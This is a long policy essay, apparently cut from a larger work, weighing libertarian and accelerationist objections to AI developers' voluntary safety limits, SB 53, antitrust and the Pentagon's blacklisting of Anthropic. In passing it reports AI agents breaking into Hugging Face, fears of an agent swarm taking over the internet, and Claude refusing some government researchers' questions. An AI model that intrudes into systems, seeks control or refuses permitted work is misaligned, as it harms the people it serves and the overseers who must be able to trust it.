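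A follower of Thierer could also accept legislation that restrains officials without putting new duties on developers. Congress might require any government request to delay a model to be made in writing, published within 30 days, and dropped after 60 days unless a court extends it. Such a law would have let OpenAI's customers read why they were waiting, and given Anthropic a written request to contest instead of a verbal account of a jailbreak. It would also remove some of the flexibility that Wu values, and officials might give companies fewer candid warnings if they knew the public would soon read them.

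## When a company's own rules bind others

A company that decides to hold back a model without pressure from officials seems to coerce nobody. Nobody else had a right to the model, and customers can buy from another company. Rivals can carry on as before, though they may feel some pressure to copy a careful company. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the employers they turned down, and he says those employers then take much more interest in the practice. But losing a good engineer to a competitor isn't coercion, and libertarians generally approve of reputation as a way to discipline companies.

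The claim that a company's own policy coerces no one is harder to defend if the law punishes the company for breaking it, if competitors agree to follow it together, or if customers have nobody else to buy from.

### Penalties under SB 53

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it uses, how it protects unreleased weights and how it ensures its staff follow these procedures. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards but must then follow the framework it published. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the framework. The same maximum applies to a materially false or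 misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

When Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, nobody fined it. If SB 53 had been in force and the deadline had been in the company's California framework, the attorney general could have sued, though the penalty depends on how serious the breach is.

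SB 53 also binds companies that never wanted a framework. Anthropic adopted one by choice in 2023, and less than three years later every developer above the size limit had to have one. Thierer's objection to mandates therefore applies to the duty to publish a framework. It is weaker against the penalty for breaking one, because the company chose what to promise, and libertarians usually want courts to hold people to their promises. A framework isn't quite a contract, though, because people make contracts freely and get something in return, whereas SB 53 obliges a company to promise something and then answer to an official for it.

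Penalties for broken promises also encourage companies to promise less. A developer that promises monthly tests and runs eleven in a year has broken its framework, while one that promises and runs a single annual test has not. Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate document for the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that a company will give the state one version and keep another that it really means. A kinder explanation is that Anthropic wants to try out a more ambitious policy without risking a lawsuit whenever it falls short. Either way, the state mostly enforces the document that promises less, although a lie about the more ambitious one could still count as a misleading statement.

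The law also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so its managers would probably worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit.

### Deception and negligence

Other laws can apply to a safety promise even if no statute required the company to make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook, for example, settled such a case and came under an FTC order in 2012. It paid no fine then, because the FTC generally needs an existing order or a specific rule before it can seek penalties. In 2019,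 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order.

Deception law works less well for promises about catastrophes. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's bioweapons threshold, and the people who would die in an epidemic may not be customers. A company that openly changes its policy also hasn't deceived anyone, unless it never meant to keep the old one. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so a deception case over that change would probably fail.

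Customers have a better chance in court when the promise is specific and affects what they buy. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that a federal judge let claims for deceptive advertising and breach of contract go ahead over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" to premium subscribers. Investors can also sue over false statements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's training calendar. But it accepts that the company probably did delay something, because it also disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

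Negligence law can hold a company to a safety practice that other companies follow, even if it never promised to follow it. A person is negligent if he fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result, and courts often judge what is reasonable by looking at what others in the same business do. If four out of five developers screen requests for nerve agent instructions and the fifth doesn't, a victim's lawyer could cite the other four as evidence that the fifth was careless. The victim would still have to prove that screening would have prevented the attack, and persuade the court that the developer was responsible for guarding against somebody else's crime.

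Courts don't treat industry practice as conclusive. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for two barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A company's own rules don't settle what counts as reasonable care either. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court held, in the case of a woman who slipped on a puddle at a Walmart, that the store's safety manual didn't set the legal standard, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires. The opposite ruling would have given companies a legal reason not to put safety rules in writing.

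Followers of Thierer can't easily object to these uses of a safety framework, because he relies on consumer protection and the common law to deal with harms that soft law fails to prevent. Amodei agrees with them about the value of liability, but he wants regulation as well. In a passage thezvi quotes, he says companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them from liability.

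### What Amodei does and what he asks for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now favoured slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects, fairly, that he doesn't explain how he reached that forecast.

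The essay proposed three steps: developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

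In his second essay, on 30 November, he proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He also described what Anthropic was already doing on its own.

| Subject | What Anthropic does by its own choice | What Amodei asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with embedded evaluators | A law requiring all frontier developers to do so |
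| AI that improves AI | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Training and release | Delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models | Power for regulators to block a dangerous model |
| Joint limits on pace | Can't impose these alone | Government mediation or a narrow antitrust waiver |

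Anthropic still lets new models do safety research during the 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also says delaying its training run helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

The legal wait would have a much larger effect. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every 120 days and can't begin the next until the latest one can help. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and reduce output from about three models a year to 2.7. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and reduce output to about 1.7 models a year. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models can keep working during the wait.

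Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. A wait required by law would be an ex ante mandate, and all of Thierer's objections to mandates would apply to it. Il Foglio suspects that Anthropic wants such a law in order to raise its rivals' costs, since a burden that a company accepts alone becomes an advantage only when the state extends it to others. Il Foglio may be right, but Anthropic's request for a law is poor evidence of that motive, because a company that sincerely feared being overtaken by careless rivals would ask for the same law.

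The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR has funding and family connections to Anthropic, though it also notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. As long as evaluation is voluntary, an Anthropic rival that distrusts METR can choose another evaluator or refuse evaluation. If evaluation became compulsory, the law would have to specify who may evaluate whom.

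### Agreements to slow down

Anthropic can wait 14 days on its own, but agreeing with Google that both would wait might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They automatically condemn a few kinds, however, such as agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could count as an agreement to restrict output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell their products.

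Courts might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, and the Court replied that this argument was an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since most potential victims of a catastrophe have no part in the market. But a company's lawyers may not want to test this in court, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

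The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they meet agreed safety standards. Felstead sees little legal danger if each company decides for itself, more if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the most if the companies make a formal agreement with one another. But the commitments and checks that would keep developers from breaking the pause are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. If a statute ordered every developer to stop, most of this problem would disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. A mandate is therefore legally safer than a voluntary pact, even though followers of Thierer should prefer the pact.

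Six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the public statements they relied on. Amodei had said certain conversations would need a waiver, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

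But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and Google hasn't behaved as if it had agreed to. It launched four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposal. The launches make it harder to show that customers lost anything, though they don't disprove an agreement, since a company can make one and cheat. Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026) reports that in late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate itself from the case and go to arbitration.

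Antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about a waiver. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety was already legal. Officials have accepted since 2014 that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks, and AI developers could probably share warnings about jailbreaks on the same basis. An agreement on when to release models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

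Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One preferred ex ante regulation of AI to any special treatment for deals between competitors.

Libertarians disagree about such deals. The economist Dominick Armentano argued for repealing the antitrust laws, and on his view developers may make any agreement, including one to wait. In a 2026 submission to antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center asked whether collaboration between competitors harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A joint slowdown would do both, at least for a while. Hayek argued in the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979) that courts should refuse to enforce agreements in restraint of trade. Developers could then make a pact but would be free to leave it, and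 each would be tempted to do so once the others had stopped. So the doctrine is unclear about an unenforced pact, but it counts against one that the state enforces or protects from newcomers.

### Refusals with no alternative

A single company might also be so important that its refusal leaves people with no alternative. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek accepted that a private seller can sometimes coerce. He imagined people who had settled in an oasis, expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, and then found that one man owned the only spring left. They would have to do whatever he demanded. A famous painter who asks too much for a portrait doesn't coerce anyone, because people can live without the portrait.

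Most customers who can't get Anthropic's next model have alternatives. Google offers strong new models, and Amodei himself says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. People can also download weaker models and run them without a company screening their questions. With these options available, it is hard to call Anthropic's six-week delay coercion, however annoying it is.

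Withholding Claude Mythos Preview came closer to the oasis case, since a small hospital without access to the model might have missed flaws that put its patients in danger. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The two cases still weren't quite alike, because the hospital had other tools and its disadvantage lasted only until competitors caught up.

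The number of rivals matters less than whether they all refuse the same things. Suppose five developers each wrongly refuse one legitimate biology question in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same question is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same list of forbidden topics, the chance is one in ten. Their frameworks are already similar, so a virologist with an unusual but innocent question might find no frontier model that will answer it, even though no company has a monopoly and the companies have no agreement with each other.

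For her, the old complaint about private gatekeepers has some force. Cerf would recognise it, and even Manne conceded that needing a true monopolist's permission might be a problem. Libertarians would usually tell her to negotiate a contract for trusted access, or wait for a competitor to decide that refused customers are worth serving. A contract works if the company can check who she is at a reasonable cost. Competition works for questions that developers refuse by mistake, but a competitor that answers everything will also serve the poisoner.

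Some smaller technology companies worry that the antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The proposed speed limit could do the same, because a new company with little revenue would find it much harder than an established one to wait 90 days before using its best model to develop the next. Lawmakers could exempt companies well behind the frontier, but customers refused by the leading developers need a rival close to the frontier, which the exemption would not cover.

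## Objecting to coercion and objecting to restraint

A virologist who can't get an answer from any frontier model has a grievance, even though nobody has forced anyone to do anything. People who take her side may be objecting to coercion, to restraint, or, as is common in arguments about AI, to both. A libertarian objects when someone forces another person to seek permission. An accelerationist thinks faster technological progress is good in itself, or nearly always good, and objects to anyone slowing it.

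Suppose a company postpones a model's release by six weeks. A libertarian may think the delay foolish but accepts that the company has the right to wait. An accelerationist objects that customers lose six weeks of a useful product, just as they would under a government order, and doesn't think the company's right to wait makes up for that. If the government instead ordered the company to release the model early, the libertarian would object and the accelerationist might be pleased.

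### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known accelerationist text is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published in October 2023. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths an AI could have prevented, if nobody had kept it from existing, are "a form of murder".

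Some delays probably do lead to deaths, but that alone doesn't make them murder. A surgeon who retires at 55 leaves some patients to die whom she could have saved, and an investor who backs a video game instead of a cancer drug may do the same, yet hardly anybody calls them murderers. Libertarians have particular reason to reject the charge, because they usually hold that people must not harm strangers but shouldn't be forced to help them. If a company owes the sick its unreleased model, the same principle could justify taxing the company to pay for their treatment. Andreessen's claim also leaves out the lives AI might end, as a critic objected in Fortune (2023).

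Andreessen may not have had companies' own delays in mind. His phrase "prevented from existing" suggests a ban, and 404 Media's headline presents his target as regulation. But he wrote "any deceleration", and his list of enemies, which he said were bad ideas and not bad people, goes beyond the state. Along with statism, central planning and bureaucracy, which a libertarian would also oppose, it includes "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation".

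Andreessen also complained of a long campaign against technology under names such as "tech ethics" and "risk management". VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto* singles out two more in its headline, "trust and safety" and ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply. Trust and safety teams deal with fraud and abuse on their own company's services. Companies set up such teams long before most laws required anything of the kind, so here Andreessen was attacking something companies had chosen to do.

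### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an online movement in 2022. Two of its founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), set out its principles under pseudonyms in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computer chip company. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy and using it up.
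2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly powerful arrangements of this kind.
3. Competition among many different approaches finds new resources better than control from the top does.
4. Regulators can't control a civilisation well, because they have incomplete information and their models of it are too simple.
5. So people should leave the system free to adapt, and help it to speed up.

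The first line draws on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about how life began, which is still speculative. Even if he is right, what the universe favours doesn't determine what people should do. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. Thermodynamics determines which reactions can happen, but not how fast they happen. A log can release the same energy by rotting for decades or by burning in an evening.

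Lines 3 and 4 are much closer to Hayek. For line 3, Beff Jezos and bayeslord rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. It says that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half an industry, measured by size, doesn't grow and the other half grows by 20 per cent a year, so average growth is 10 per cent. A year later the growing companies make up about 55 per cent of the industry, and average growth has risen to 10.9 per cent. If all the companies had grown at the same rate, the average would have stayed the same.

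But "fitness" in this example only means growth. A company can grow faster by dropping a safeguard that protects strangers, and selection would then favour dropping it. The theorem also gives no reason to object to a cautious company. Beff Jezos and bayeslord want to encourage variety in everything, and a developer that waits while its rivals hurry adds variety. Only their wish to speed things up, in line 5, counts against such a developer.

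### When a company holds back alone

Anthropic acted by itself when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. A libertarian has nothing to object to, since Anthropic owned the model and offered it to the partners it chose. An accelerationist has a complaint, though perhaps a small one, since Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that same spring that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. The accelerationist's complaint grows stronger with the company's lead, because a delay then holds back the whole technology more. The length of the lead doesn't change the libertarian's answer, except perhaps in a case like Hayek's oasis.

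Many critics of AI companies' calls for a slowdown take the libertarian position on this case, or at least talk as if they do. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that the most common hostile response was that the signatories could simply stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for begging the government to halt their own work. Sacks later told OpenAI and Anthropic much the same.

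Some of this is taunting. A critic who says "just stop" may be confident that nobody will, and may think it would be a disaster if they did. But the critic still concedes that a company can restrain itself without wronging anybody, which is incompatible with believing the charge of murder.

### When rivals agree to slow down

The signatories replied that competition prevents any one company from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two developers might both prefer a slower race, but each gains by hurrying if the other waits, and loses even more by waiting if the other hurries.

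Libertarians usually recommend a contract for this sort of problem, but antitrust law may forbid this contract, as Felstead warned. A libertarian who opposes antitrust law should welcome the waiver Amodei has asked for, since it would remove a legal prohibition and compel nobody. She would object only if the state then forced companies to join the contract or stay in it.

For an accelerationist, an agreement among companies to delay is worse than a delay by one company, because no competitor is left to keep advancing and the whole frontier slows. Andreessen also put cartels on his list of enemies, which gives him a separate reason to object.

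According to The AI Daily Brief, Thierer responded to the July letter by calling it outrageous that the country's two leading AI companies would ask the government to press for worldwide limits on the entire industry. He also argued that a mandatory global body would leave America more vulnerable without restraining China. His objection to a mandatory body fits his doctrine, but his argument about China doesn't depend on coercion, because America would fall behind just as far if its companies slowed down voluntarily.

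An accelerationist might support slowing down if it led to faster progress overall. The technology writer Venkatesh Rao published an essay in September 2026 called *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", summarizes the case by adapting a military saying about not rushing a task (Rao, 2026).

Whether the saying is true depends on how much the extra work reduces the risk of an accident and how long the resulting halt would last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying carries a 20 per cent chance of an accident after which governments would halt AI development for 18 months. The expected delay is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 months. If two months of extra security work cut the chance to 5 per cent, the expected delay would be 2 + 0.05 × 18 = 2.9 months, so the cautious route would be faster on average. If the work cut the chance only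 to 10 per cent, the expected delay would be 3.8 months and hurrying would be faster. The interruptions to Fable 5 and to OpenAI's training in 2026 lasted only weeks, so they alone wouldn't justify a long delay on accelerationist grounds, though a worse accident could bring a longer halt.

Someone who wants to reach advanced AI as soon as possible can therefore accept a pause that prevents a longer one, unless they reject every slowdown solely because they think it causes deaths.

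### When a law requires testing

Libertarian and accelerationist objections overlap most when a law would require tests before release. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a 'DMV for AI'", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's comparison suits both kinds of critic, because a driver at the DMV needs an official's permission and has to wait for it. Pethokoukis (2026), writing for readers who favour growth and progress, also objected to permission in the title *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*.

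The two kinds of critic would still disagree about some laws. A mandatory test that took an hour and never stopped a release would hardly bother an accelerationist, but a libertarian would question why it was required. An accelerationist might also accept a single federal test if it replaced fifty slower state tests.

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball describes himself as torn between libertarianism and conservatism. He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including pauses, bans and rules about algorithmic discrimination, but supports rules to prevent people from using AI to cause catastrophes. He argues that such disasters are terrible in themselves, that national defence is one of the reasons for having a state, and that companies have too little incentive to prevent damage far larger than they could pay for.

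Ball's remaining argument is strategic. Once AI models could serve as weapons, he says, national security officials were certain to take an interest, and they might try to keep the best models for themselves. He argues that libertarians who deny the danger will only briefly delay government involvement. He thinks they should help design a limited role for the state before officials take an unlimited one. He would put private institutions between the government and the developers, as in his proposal for private regulators.

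Events since then support the prediction. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and Vice President JD Vance said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". About 15 months later, Axios reported that the White House was preparing to vet new models. Refusing officials any formal role evidently didn't keep them out, and it left developers negotiating with no rules to appeal to. This doesn't show that Ball's remedy would work, because officials who get a small role can try to enlarge it.

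Ball also defended the July letter, comparing it to preparing for a storm when the forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of one. He can defend it and still oppose a pause, since having a plan for slowing down doesn't commit anyone to using it. An accelerationist who thinks slowing AI is wrong has less reason to want the plan.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on how people use its product. The company had agreed in June 2024 to supply Claude to the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) for classified work. The contract limited how the military could use the model, and Ball said in a podcast conversation with Mounk that the Trump administration kept basically the same restrictions when it expanded the deal in July 2025. That autumn a new official, Emil Michael, decided the restrictions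 were too burdensome.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Ball, Anthropic gave way on some points but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which can find and kill people with no human involved. "Lawful" would have been a weak limit on surveillance because, as Ball explained, the government can often buy personal data from commercial brokers, and the relevant laws don't count analysing it as surveillance. It used to cost too much to have an analyst follow an ordinary person's movements, but an AI agent could do it for almost nothing.

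According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, officials threatened that if Anthropic refused, they might cancel its contract, force it to comply under the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence), or designate it a supply chain risk. Governments normally reserve that label for companies with ties to hostile states, such as Huawei.

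Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. After the deadline passed, he announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. That evening Altman announced that OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, the deal contained the same two prohibitions Anthropic had asked for.

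On 3 March Hegseth issued a formal determination under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one of the statutes and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports her point that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which it would not do with a suspected saboteur.

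In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. That statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list implies bad intent. The majority disagreed, holding that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that, on the majority's view, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

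The government did have a case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. They could depend on Anthropic and still worry that it would stop cooperating, so calling the company indispensable and dangerous in the same week was not the contradiction R Street thought it was. It is harder to explain why officials accepted the same limits from OpenAI that they had refused from Anthropic.

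The government did not need a blacklist to address this worry. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and a libertarian would defend its freedom to do so. The coercion was in targeting Anthropic's other customers. The designation is legally narrower than Hegseth announced. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says it covers contractors' work for the government, and that its effect on their ordinary office software depends on the case. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

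Libertarian organisations took Anthropic's side. The Cato Institute joined a brief supporting the company, and Cato legal scholar Thomas Berry argued that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to abandon its guidelines. Huddleston, now at Cato, said that whatever one thinks of the safeguards, the Pentagon had made a private company choose between changing its product and being blacklisted. In *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (2026), she proposed that Congress restrain the government's use of AI, for example by stopping agencies from buying bulk data they couldn't otherwise collect. She noted that none of her data and surveillance proposals would restrict AI development.

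R Street, where Thierer works, went further and said that innovation depends on companies being able to make "durable commitments" about how people will use their technology. R Street was referring to limits on use, but the same reasoning applies to a promise not to release a dangerous model. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point to the appeals court in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

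That summer the Commerce Department pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction, towards a stricter filter on Fable 5. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* objects that officials "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols. Within a few months, the same government had tried to force Anthropic to loosen one set of limits and tighten another, and a libertarian can object to both as coercion.

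An accelerationist has to work out which actions sped AI up. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in more ways, which might count as progress, but it tried to achieve this by damaging a leading developer. The idea that slowing AI is wrong doesn't rule out forcing a company to go faster.

### Where the two objections differ

| Case | Objecting to coercion | Objecting to slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| A company withholds its own model | No objection | Objects, more strongly if the company has a long lead |
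| Rivals agree to slow down | Objects if the state forces companies to join or stay | Objects, unless the slowdown prevents a longer one |
| A law requires testing | Objects | Objects if the tests cause delay |
| A government punishes a company for limiting use | Objects | Depends on whether the punishment speeds AI up |

A person can consistently hold both objections by thinking that a slowdown would be a serious mistake but that companies have a right to make it. Sacks may hold this view. If every month matters in the race with China, as he says, a voluntary delay by America's two leading developers would do serious harm. Telling them to go ahead with a delay therefore makes sense only if he puts their freedom first or doubts that they will slow down.

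Andreessen combines the two objections by listing both state planning and deceleration as enemies. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant". The two objections are easy to hold together as long as governments are trying to slow progress. They are harder to reconcile when a company slows down by choice, or when a government that wants faster progress punishes a company for setting limits.

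In Townhall, Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center calls Trump "the tech accelerationist" and praises him both for rejecting a slowdown and for preferring competition and voluntary audits to a central regulator. Ossowski supports safeguards that companies adopt under the September accord, so his objection is to an industry-wide slowdown and the waiver that would permit it.

### What the critics cite

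Opponents of companies' own safety policies mostly don't cite Thierer or Hayek, which suggests that permissionless innovation isn't the main basis for their opposition. Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite England, Fisher and the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land. Their complaint about regulators' incomplete information closely resembles Hayek's knowledge problem, but they don't mention him. Ossowski names neither Hayek nor Thierer.

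Andreessen is the main exception. He invokes Hayek's knowledge problem and attacks the precautionary principle in terms similar to Wildavsky's. But he uses Hayek to argue against centralised economies, and a company deciding when to sell its own product isn't a centralised economy. When he condemns deceleration in general, he appeals to the lives AI could save.

The writers who rely most directly on Thierer and Hayek are arguing about government. Dickinson cites both to argue against new statutes. In 2026, Thierer himself criticized bills in Congress, informal federal review and a possible global body. His institute and Cato both defended Anthropic's right to keep its limits.

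Critics of the companies themselves mainly raise concerns about competition and question the companies' motives. Ossowski says an AI slowdown would freeze the competition and protect a "duopoly", and he notes that Anthropic asked for its antitrust waiver while preparing to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. Others called the July letter virtue signalling or asked why China would wait.

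Suspicion of this kind is reasonable when a company asks for a law that would burden its rivals. It is a much weaker objection to a safeguard the company applies to itself, because a filter that blocks nerve agent instructions works just as well if the company installed it for publicity. A bad motive still gives outsiders a reason to check whether the filter exists.

Many critics also expect less from AI than the companies do. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) says the July letter revived 2023 fears of an AI beyond human control. The blogger thezvi, who supports pacing, argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that even the letter's opponents, who want AI to go fast, don't imagine very fast progress. If he is right, part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. A libertarian and an accelerationist could both change their minds about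 a particular precaution, without giving up a principle, if they came to expect much more dangerous models.

Counting citations can't rule out influence. Andreessen's firm had Thierer on its podcast eight years before the manifesto, and people absorb ideas without remembering where they found them. But using Thierer's argument against a company's voluntary delay requires adding the premise that slowing AI is wrong even when nobody is forced to do it, and that premise comes from the accelerationists.
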